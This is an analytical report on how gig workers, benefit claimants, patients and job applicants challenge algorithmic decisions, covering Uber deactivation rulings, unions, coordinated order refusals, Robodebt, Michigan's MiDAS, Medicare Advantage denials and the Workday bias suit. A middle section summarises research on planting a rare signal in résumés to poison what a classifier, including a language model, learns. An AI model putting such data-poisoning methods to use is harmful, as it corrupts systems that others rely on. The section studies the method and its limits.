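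Uber's run of defeats may only reflect how the company behaved before the first one, because a ruling comes months after the deactivation. The dates of the deactivations are better evidence of whether Uber learned from the rulings. Rehman, the Uber Eats courier who applied on 30 December 2025, had 21 days from his deactivation to do so. Unless he got an extension, he lost his account on or after 9 December, more than two months after the Hotak ruling and about a month after the Warraich one. Uber Eats did not contest that the deactivation was unfair. The Commission's summary of the issues includes the phrase "tactical reinstatement", so the question of what a platform owes a worker after restoring the account was evidently still coming up.

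One courier's case cannot show how common such deactivations still are. If Uber has improved, the drivers it now treats fairly don't appear in any ruling. A fall in claims per thousand deactivations would be better evidence of improvement, but Uber would have to publish the number of deactivations.

A platform might find it cheaper to lose claims than to investigate more carefully before deactivating drivers. As a rough example, suppose it closes 500 accounts a year, 100 of them wrongly, and each wrongly removed driver loses A$6,000 before she gets back to work. If ten of the 100 claim, the platform pays A$60,000. A more careful investigation would cost A$200 per account, or A$100,000. If it prevented half of the mistakes, it would save only A$30,000 in lost pay, so it would pay for itself only if a third of the wrongly removed drivers claimed. Legal fees would lower that share. Drivers with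 a second app would raise it because the Commission takes their other earnings into account. These drivers can better withstand a deactivation, but their claims do less to deter the platform.

Laws that prescribe a procedure seem to change more. Uber, for example, promises to send couriers in Seattle the evidence against them, as the city's ordinance requires. This system correction improves only the procedure and leaves the fraud detector and its threshold unchanged.

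Australian law also lets platform workers challenge unfair terms in their contracts, so a claim could change the rules themselves. According to Mondaq's *Unfair contract claims and the gig economy*, an Uber driver has challenged terms that let the company penalise drivers for cancellations even when the app malfunctioned, and restrict their access over unsubstantiated accusations. The driver wants the Commission to strike out or rewrite those terms. An order would formally change only that driver's contract, but Uber would find it awkward to defend the same wording against the next driver.

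Uber has also responded to its defeats by asking the government to change the law. After the speeding case, its head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, called for a system that "properly balances procedural fairness with the need to keep the public safe". Kaine wanted Uber to invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". A company that loses enough cases may find it cheaper to lobby for a different legal test than to meet the existing requirements.

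### Cost, and the workers left out

Business groups say that such laws will make rides more expensive and harder to find. Billet, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the Illinois bill would raise labour and compliance costs, which companies would probably pass on in higher fares. He was discussing the whole bill, and most of the cost would presumably come from collective bargaining over pay. Hearings alone should be cheap. Chicago's 30,000 deactivations average about 4,000 a year. If each one led to a review costing $200, the total would be $800,000, or 1.6 cents a trip when spread over 50 million trips.

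Taxpayers bear some of the cost too. The Fair Work Commission's president has called the growth in its overall workload "unsustainable". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes* (2026), the draft of the official review, recommended that the government monitor whether the Commission has enough resources to handle new kinds of case promptly.

Other critics think the laws protect too few people. The Centre for Future Work's *Submission to the Closing Loopholes Review* warned that Australia's employee-like category may exclude many vulnerable workers. The six-month condition excludes new workers, who may be the most likely to trip a fraud filter because the platform has little history to compare them with. A wrongful deactivation may also remove a worker's protection against the next one. Hotak's lawyers pointed out that after more than a month off the app, he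 no longer had six months of continuous work, so on their reading Uber could have deactivated him again the next day and he would have had no claim.

There are reasons to limit who can bring a claim. If a tribunal heard every dispute over a weekend courier's account, people who live on the work would wait longer. A consultant who sets her own prices on a marketplace can also protect herself better than a driver can. The EU directive has no six-month condition, but it excludes from Article 11 some self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform as a business. An older EU regulation on online marketplaces gives them a right to reasons and an internal complaints procedure, but it was not designed for people who depend on weekly income, as couriers do.

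## Unions, strikes and coordinated refusals

If one driver leaves, a platform can ignore it because other drivers pick up her trips, but they can take only a limited number of extra trips. In the earlier example, a platform collects $4,000 a year in fees from each of 10,000 drivers and gains another $1,000 from each by cutting their pay. Suppose the drivers who stay can handle up to 20% more trips.

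| Drivers who leave | Drivers whose trips nobody covers | Platform's income if it keeps the cut | Platform's income if it restores the old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | $50 million | $40 million |
| 2,000 | 400 | $48 million | $40 million |
| 3,000 | 1,600 | $42 million | $40 million |
| 4,000 | 2,800 | $36 million | $40 million |

The first 1,600 or so departures cost the platform nothing. Once more than a third of its drivers are ready to leave, the platform does better by restoring the old pay for everyone, which is a system correction. But a driver who wants the old pay back has little reason to leave first, because she loses her income if too few others follow, and she would get the old pay even if she stayed, as long as enough others left.

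### Unions as collective voice

Unions are the oldest answer to this problem. Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, applied Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice to American workplaces and gave two reasons why a dissatisfied employee stays silent. Many working conditions, such as safety or the speed of a production line, affect everyone, so an employee who complains alone bears the whole burden and gets a small part of the benefit. She also risks being fired. A union spreads the burden among its members, and American law gives employees who act together protection from retaliation that it does not give someone acting alone.

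A union also changes whose wishes count. Without one, a firm responds most to the workers who might leave, who tend to be young and mobile. A union needs the other workers' votes too. In the game between a driver and a platform, the platform could always ignore a driver who had no other app, but in a union her vote counts as much as any other member's.

If unions give workers a voice, their members should quit less often, even when they earn the same as other workers. Freeman tested this in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980), using several large surveys. In one that followed American households from 1968 to 1974, 5.8% of union workers quit in an average year, compared with 9.0% of other workers. The gap remained after he controlled for wages, age, occupation and other differences. Freeman thought grievance procedures were an important reason. Of major union contracts, 99%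 had such a procedure and 95% let an outside arbitrator settle disputes, compared with 30% and 11% in a survey of non-union firms.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, a study of trucking companies, also found fewer quits at unionised firms, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for pay and benefits. Truckers may have stayed because the union won them more money, not because it gave them a way to complain. Lewin objects that Freeman and Medoff emphasise voice and neglect power. I find this persuasive for platform work, where drivers can already complain in plenty of ways but have little means of making the company act. A low quit rate also cannot show whether a union got a bad rule changed.

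### What platform work changes

Couriers for the same app may never meet, and some leave within a month, but they still organise through chat groups or in places where the app brings them together. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) describes a strike in Delhi by workers for a quick-commerce company, which delivers groceries within minutes. They said the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. The company raised payouts after they switched off their IDs in the app and stopped accepting orders. Workers also thought the app's selfie checks were unfair, but the strike was about pay, and there is no sign that the checks changed.

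The bigger obstacle is legal, because platforms usually treat their workers as self-employed and American law on union organising does not protect independent contractors. A platform may therefore be able to close an organiser's account where an employer could not legally have fired her. Competition law can also treat self-employed people who agree on a minimum price as a cartel.

Competition law can restrict collective agreements that cover self-employed platform workers. In 2018 the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr signed a collective agreement with the union 3F, one of the first for platform workers anywhere. It let cleaners become employees and set a minimum hourly fee for those who stayed freelance. In 2020 the Danish competition authority objected to the minimum fee, and Hilfr agreed to drop it. The European Commission has since reduced the risk of such objections with its 2022 guidelines,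 which say that EU competition law does not prevent self-employed people who work alone through labour platforms from bargaining collectively over their working conditions.

### Agreements about algorithms and deactivation

Spain's rider law of 2021 began as an agreement between the government, the main employers' associations and the two largest unions, CCOO and UGT. It presumes that delivery riders who work under a platform's control are employees. It also requires every company, not just platforms, to tell its works council (the body employees elect to represent them) about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

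The law requires the company to inform the works council, but not to negotiate with it or change anything. The right also only helps riders who have a council. Deliveroo left Spain within months of the law taking effect. Glovo kept using self-employed riders despite repeated fines, and didn't announce that it would employ them until December 2024. So for more than three years, Glovo's self-employed riders had no works council that could use the new right on their behalf.

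Just Eat already employed riders in Spain, and in December 2021 it signed an agreement with CCOO and UGT that went further than the law. The company must tell workers' representatives what data its algorithms use, have people supervise the algorithms, and exclude data such as sex or ethnic origin that could lead to discrimination. A joint committee deals with questions about the algorithm. In principle, it could get a faulty rule changed for all riders before any of them filed a complaint. But its work is not public, so it is unclear whether the committee has changed anything.

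In Britain, Uber recognised the GMB union in May 2021, three months after the Supreme Court ruled that its drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay. GMB can represent drivers who lose their accounts, but only case by case. Uber still introduced dynamic pricing less than two years after the agreement.

Deliveroo's British riders had less success. In 2016 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) asked the company to recognise it for riders in part of London. Deliveroo refused, and the union spent seven years in litigation. The Supreme Court ruled against it in November 2023, largely because riders could send someone else to do their deliveries, which the judges thought inconsistent with employment. Deliveroo therefore did not have to bargain with the IWGB, and it had meanwhile signed a voluntary agreement with another union, GMB, that kept riders self-employed.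 Companies that can choose which union to bargain with will probably choose one that asks for less, as the GMB agreement suggests.

### Changing what the software learns

Workers may have another kind of leverage if a platform trains its software on data about them. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how many people would have to coordinate changes to their own data to alter what the software learns.

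Suppose a freelance marketplace uses software to label some profiles "expert". A group of freelancers agrees to put an unusual dash throughout their résumés and to get those résumés labelled "expert" in the training data. They want the software to associate the dash with expertise, so that it will give the label to anyone who uses the dash. Hardt and colleagues proved that their success is at least

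S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

where:

- S is the share of all people who would get the label if they added the dash.
- α is the group's share of the people in the training data.
- ξ is the largest share of résumés that would contain the dash anyway.
- Δ measures the competing evidence. Among ordinary résumés with the dash, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of "expert".
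- ε measures how far the software falls short of the best possible classifier. It is 0 for a perfect one and must be below 0.5.

The simplest case is when ε is 0. For any résumé with the dash, the software then weighs the group's examples, all labelled "expert", against ordinary examples that may have other labels. The group fails only on résumés where the ordinary examples outweigh its own, and there are few of these if hardly anyone else uses the dash.

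Now suppose 500 out of 100,000 freelancers take part, so α is 0.5%. The dash would appear in 0.1% of résumés anyway, Δ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The first bracket is 0.995/0.005 = 199, and the second is 0.91/0.8 = 1.1375. Multiplying both by 0.001 gives about 0.23, so the dash would work for at least 77% of people. Other sizes and signals give these guarantees:

| Size of the group | Dash in 0.01% of other résumés | Dash in 0.1% | Dash in 1% |
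|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 89% | none | none |
| 500 people | 98% | 77% | none |
| 1,000 people | 99% | 89% | none |

"None" means the formula doesn't guarantee success, though the group might still succeed. A rare signal matters as much as a large group.

Hardt and colleagues also tested the idea on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelance platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict IT skills. When they changed both the text and the label, they could reliably control the model's output with fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the training data.

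But freelancers can usually change only their text, since the platform or its clients decide the labels. In the text-only version of the experiment, only people who already had the desired label added the dash. About 10% of them, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill, had to take part before the model included the skill among its predictions. Even then, the model did not consistently rank it first.

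A platform that discovered the trick could delete the dash before training. Clients might also hire people who are not experts, and other freelancers would drop down the search results. Hardt and colleagues describe a less objectionable use, in which a group trains the software to ignore certain information, such as a sensitive personal characteristic. This takes more knowledge of the data, which a group can get by pooling its members' files.

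The method would be hard to use against a fraud detector, because the platform decides which couriers to label as fraudulent. Couriers in good standing could all deliver to the same regular customers to teach the detector that repeat orders are innocent, but it might suspend them before it learned this. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) points out that changing one's data can be risky and develops ways for a group to estimate the effect before it acts.

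Other recent work is also less encouraging than the original bound. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that success can drop from 100% to just under 60% when members follow the plan imperfectly. Two groups with different aims can also reduce each other's success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's effectiveness fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to more groups and finds that the outcome depends on their sizes and how closely their goals match. Such conflicts seem likely on a platform with drivers in dozens of countries and several rival unions.

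Privacy protection can also hinder collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies firms that train models with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. This protects workers from exposure but makes it harder for a small group to influence the model.

Joining also has to be worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member gives up c to join and that outsiders get a share γ of the benefit members get. A person then gains by joining only if the group's success, S, is greater than c / (1 − γ), where full success is worth 1. If members give up 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, the group must already be more than 50% successful. If outsiders get 95% instead, nobody gains by joining, however successful the group is.

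### Refusing low offers

In 2019 two DoorDash couriers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started #DeclineNow, a campaign that urged couriers to refuse any order paying less than $7. They had noticed that when a courier turned down an order, the app seemed to offer it to someone else for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents.

Two researchers from the résumé experiments later helped build a mathematical model of the campaign. In their main example, one order arrives every minute and takes half an hour to deliver. The app offers it to a randomly chosen available courier for $4, then adds 25 cents after each refusal. Campaign members wait for $7, while all other couriers accept any offer.

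With 30 couriers or fewer, no more than one is ever free at a time. The app has to keep raising its offer to the same person, so a member gets $7 for an order that a non-member would have taken for $4, or $6 more an hour at two orders an hour. Nobody benefits from other people's refusals, so every courier has a good reason to join.

With more couriers than work, the incentive can reverse. The offer reaches $7 only after 12 refusals, so members get that price only if the offer goes to members 13 times in a row. If half of the free couriers are members, the chance of that is one in 8,192, and non-members take almost every order, at an average of about $4.25. If nine in ten are members, the chance rises to 25%, but non-members still take the other orders, at an average of $5.14. Non-members wait less than members and still benefit from the refusals.

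On average, couriers in the model earn more with the campaign than without it, however few take part. But the members themselves earn more by taking part only if the group is large enough and the surplus of couriers is small enough. The model assumes driving costs of $3.60 an order, so a courier who turns down $4 gives up only 40 cents.

Members could reduce the surplus of couriers by working in shifts. Suppose there are 100 couriers, 80 of them members, and enough work for 30. If the members split into two shifts, only 60 couriers are online at once, and with four shifts, 40. But the members' share of those online falls from 80% to 67% and then to 50%, so non-members can take more of the low-paying orders. Shifts therefore help large groups most, and they take much more coordination than telling people to refuse anything under $7.

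There is little real-world evidence that coordinated refusals raise pay. In an experiment by couriers in a Facebook group, those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before costs, and those who declined low offers made $21.15. This shows that being selective can increase a courier's earnings, but not that acting as a group raised anyone's pay, because a courier who waits for better orders might earn more even if nobody else waits. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange reported in 2023 that Deliveroo had raised its offer for one delivery from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals. That supports the couriers' theory about how such apps set pay, but it was a single order.

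*Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes Uber and Lyft drivers switching off their apps together so that the software detects a shortage and raises fares. The tactic uses the platform's pricing rule without changing it. The drivers earn more that evening but have to repeat it the next day, and the company can rewrite the rule whenever the tactic becomes too expensive.

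### When the ranking punishes a strike

A platform can also penalize workers for refusing without deactivating them. Until late 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts through the app each week. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m. on Monday, others from 3 p.m., and the rest from 5 p.m., when the best shifts were often gone. The statistics measured how reliably riders turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours ahead could lose points.

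Three unions from the CGIL federation sued Deliveroo, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the company's ranking of riders was discriminatory. The software treated riders who missed a shift because they were ill, caring for a child or on strike the same as riders who hadn't felt like working. Deliveroo argued in effect that it treated everybody alike, but the court found that this put riders with legally protected reasons for absence at a disadvantage. The company already excused some absences, such as those caused by a fault in the app, so it could have excused others.

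The ranking was particularly damaging to strikes. Riders who gave a day's notice would keep their points but give Deliveroo time to fill their shifts. Riders who stopped work without warning could put pressure on the company, but they might get worse shifts the following week without any manager deciding to punish them.

The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. The company had already stopped using the booking system in Italy, so the judgment cannot have caused that change, though the lawsuit might have contributed. The case matters beyond Deliveroo because it showed that unions could challenge the rule itself, without finding a rider who could prove that he had lost a particular shift because of the ranking.

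Other platforms' systems could have a similar effect. Instacart gave priority to workers who completed the most deliveries, and a week on strike would presumably lower that number. Uber and DoorDash predict who is likely to accept an offer, so a courier who joins #DeclineNow may receive fewer offers. She would find this much harder to prove than the Italian riders did, because she has no published points or booking times to compare. Unions could ask platforms to leave strike days and refused offers out of their rankings, but they would need access to the software or its data to check that the platforms had done so.

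### Public campaigns

Workers can also try to embarrass a company into changing. On 13 January 2025, 12 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote an open letter to Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber. Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers* sets out their demands:

- a public register of the algorithms the companies use to manage workers
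- an explanation with every algorithmic decision, including how to challenge it
- permission for workers, their representatives and public interest groups to test the algorithms.

Testing would be the most useful of these for correcting systems. A union that could run records of made-up couriers through a fraud detector might find within an afternoon that it mistakes regular customers for accomplices. The union could learn from a register which detectors exist, but not how often they are wrong.

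The letter is not known to have led to a public register or any change in the companies' software. This is unsurprising, since the companies could ignore it without losing drivers, customers or a court case. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to make some of the same disclosures and carries fines. The letter may have helped publicise the issue, but it is weak evidence that companies will make such changes when asked.

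Some public campaigns have succeeded quickly. In 2020, after protests over A-level grades that an algorithm had generated, the British government replaced those grades with teachers' grades. DeVrio and colleagues cite this as an example of systemic change. The students were not customers and could not take their exams elsewhere. But they all received their grades on the same day, so they could see that thousands of others had the same complaint, and their parents could vote against the government at the next election. Couriers, by contrast, lose their accounts one at a time, and few customers hear about it.

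Couriers can try to bring customers into the dispute. Instacart workers did this with the #DeleteInstacart campaign, which asked customers to delete the app. The company loses revenue from each customer who does, but it is hard to persuade enough people to give up a service that works well for them.

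## Benefit claimants, patients and job applicants

Benefit claimants, patients and job applicants usually find it even harder than couriers to pressure a deployer by leaving. A patient recovering from a broken leg cannot realistically look for another insurer. If voice depends on a threat to leave, it should work even less well for these people.

### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using software to look for benefit claimants it had overpaid. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, divided each person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming.

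Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. To prove otherwise, she needs payslips, possibly very old ones, because the scheme covered payments back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

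In Australia's robodebt scheme, the government was both the deployer and the payer, and it had presented the scheme as a budget measure, so it gained from every debt a claimant paid. The scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Claimants first appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual debts. In 2016 the tribunal began to question whether income averaging had any legal basis. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission later counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is about one for every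 900 people who paid.

The department accepted these losses one at a time and carried on. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the cases public. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the commission's finding that the department avoided bad publicity by not appealing. Correcting individual cases therefore helped protect the system, because each correction removed a claimant who had a good legal argument.

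The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. That is less than one decision a week per person. The staff had other work, but they could have found the problem just by counting the reasons the department kept losing.

Victoria Legal Aid then took test cases to the Federal Court. After its first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the judges with no dispute to decide. Uber tried something similar when it reopened Mohammad Hotak's account just before its response was due. Victoria Legal Aid's second client, Deanna Amato, however, had already lost a tax refund to the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded her case and stopped relying on averaging alone to raise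 debts.

A class action began at about the same time. Its first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that the royal commission then uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account. In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

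The court approved that agreement in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will receive an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). People who did not register by 6 March 2026 get nothing, a condition set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it took from benefit claimants. The government would presumably not have started the scheme if it had foreseen this, but much of the cost came after the ministers responsible had lost office, and taxpayers are paying it.

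The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Several are meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions, which would make individual appeals more likely to get the system corrected. Two years after the report, Australia's main welfare council complained that the government had not carried out all of the recommendations, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

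### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency bought a $52 million computer system called MiDAS, partly to reduce fraud and raise revenue. Bridge Michigan reported that from October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and impose large penalties without anyone checking the system's conclusions.

The system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Early reports counted just over 20,000 wrongly accused people, while the University of Michigan (2024) gives about 40,000. If the lower count and the 93% come from the same review, that review covered only about 22,000 cases, and the error rate for all 50,000 may have been different.

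The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people accused of fraud proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, the agency's finding of fraud was upheld in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Unlike in the earlier example of a fraud detector, the success rate of appeals in Michigan nearly matched the share of accusations that were wrong, probably because so few of the accused had committed fraud.

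The United Auto Workers union and a legal centre backed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automated accusations that August. By January 2017 its staff had moved away from the automated process and its director had a different job, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). The agency settled the union's case the following month. It changed the process without a court order, though the lawsuit may well have helped to bring about the change.

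Compensation took much longer. Claimants began a class action in September 2015, and the state argued that it did not owe them damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state then settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval of the settlement in January 2024.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, only about 8,100 people qualified for the Michigan settlement, because it covers people whose money the state first seized on or after 9 March 2015. That date is six months before the class action began, and Michigan law gives people six months to give notice of such a claim. People whose money the state first seized earlier got nothing from the settlement, even if the accusations against them were equally baseless. The settlement averages about $2,500 a person before lawyers' fees.

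Michigan kept MiDAS but had staff review the fraud referrals. Staff closed nearly all of the 300,000 referrals that the agency recorded between January 2020 and December 2022. The agency also had about 800,000 fraud investigations open at the end of that period and had not paid the claim in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment benefits during the pandemic, but an honest claimant could now wait months for money because nobody had yet examined the suspicion against them.

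### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. More than 30 million of them are covered by private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. Members may also pay premiums.

Insurers require members to get approval before many expensive treatments. The figures below come from three reports:

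- KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health research organisation, covers all Medicare Advantage insurers.
- KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer data from the largest six.
- HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the federal health department's inspector general, examines requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay.

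| Requests | Denied | Denials that patients or doctors appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Largest six insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 12% | not published | 67% |
| Nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed only about 470,000 of these denials and won about 380,000 of the appeals.

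An appeal may succeed because the doctor left out a document the first time, not because the insurer made a mistake. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. The 95% success rate is unusual even for care after a hospital stay. Insurers reversed only 43% of the denials that patients appealed for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association.

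When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, a safeguard that platform workers mostly lack. Insurers in Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, which are also government-regulated, face no such automatic review, and they reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025. The inspector general has suggested that insurers look at appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will check a refusal. This is plausible, although the three markets also cover different patients. The safeguard doesn't help the great majority of patients who never appeal a denial.

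### Why denial can remain profitable

A reversal usually makes an insurer pay only what it should have paid in the first place. The average nursing facility stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Suppose that wrongly denying a stay saves an insurer $10,000, because it still has to pay for some care at home. Each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle, and 95% of appeals succeed. If a is the share of patients who appeal, the insurer's average gain from a wrong denial is

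$10,000 × (1 − 0.95a) − $500 × a = $10,000 × (1 − a)

The insurer comes out ahead unless everyone appeals. A penalty could change this, as in the game between a driver and a platform. The last column shows how large the penalty would have to be if the insurer paid it only after losing an appeal.

| Patients who appeal | Insurer's average gain per wrong denial | Penalty per reversal that would cancel the gain |
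|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $9,980 | $5.3 million |
| 18% | $8,200 | $48,000 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $10,500 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

Automatic outside review of every denial would have the same effect as everyone appealing. It would be expensive, but regulators could reserve it for the services with the highest reversal rates.

The insurer could save less than $10,000, because a patient who goes home too early may fall and return to hospital at the insurer's expense. Members can also change plans, but an insurer that treats a costly patient badly may gain if that patient leaves, unless the extra that Medicare pays for sicker members covers the cost of their care.

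Insurers also have a good argument that some denials are right and save public money. Traditional Medicare, which has no shareholders, refused 22.9% of the requests it reviewed in 2024, though it requires approval for only a few services that are prone to overuse.

### Lawsuits over algorithm-assisted denials

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth, in November 2023.

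The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care they will need. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports that the complaint alleges patients won about 90% of their appeals but only 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter also describes internal documents requiring naviHealth's staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction or risk discipline. Reviewers who would be punished for disagreeing lack the authority that meaningful human review requires.

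UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The inspector general found that in June 2024, seven months after the lawsuit began, naviHealth denied 14% of nursing facility requests, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures don't show what part the software played in the denials.

The judge decided that federal Medicare law blocked several of the patients' claims. He let them sue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. This is a narrow basis for challenging an algorithm, since an insurer could avoid the same claim by changing its documents to mention the software.

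The lawsuit has already forced UnitedHealth to disclose more than a patient could learn through an appeal. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' judgment, how much money the company expected to save and how it rewarded staff. The order allows UnitedHealth to withhold the data, rules and source code.

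The patients also argue that they overpaid for their insurance, according to their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). In effect, they are suing as customers who paid for a doctor's decision and did not get one. UnitedHealth wants to raise the filed-rate defence, a rule that stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved.

The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). By then, four years will have passed since they sued. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth let software replace its doctors. Humana faces a similar case over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over a different system that allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one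 a second.

### Suing the company that sold the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination instead of the employers. Workday's customers are the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

American discrimination law mainly regulates employers, so Mobley had to show that it also covered a software company. He argued that Workday was an "employment agency", but the court disagreed because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates for employers. He also argued that Workday was an "agent" of employers. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include an employer's agents (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

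In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be an employer's agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that rejecting and advancing candidates is traditionally the employer's job, and that employers had plausibly delegated it to Workday. A company that sells an employer a spreadsheet would not be an agent under this theory, even if the employer used it to sort applicants, because the employer would still do the sorting. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

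Suing the vendor also makes a pattern easier to find. Suppose software advances 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. An employer with 50 older applicants would advance about 20 of them instead of 25, which could easily be chance. Across 200 such employers, the software would advance about 4,000 of 10,000 older applicants instead of 5,000, and chance could not explain that difference.

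In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other people over 40 to join a collective action on age discrimination. Unlike most class actions, a collective action includes only people who sign up. Workday objected that its software might affect applicants differently at each employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge answered that Mobley had alleged "a unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The permission was preliminary, and Workday could challenge it after the two sides exchanged evidence.

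Mobley also had to continue without much help from the government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had supported him earlier. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using the theory of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Under this theory, a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Private lawsuits can still use it.

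In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and cited two federal appeal courts that had said so, according to HR Dive. The age claim was still pending in November. In June the judge also ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The location of the company's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for those claims, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported.

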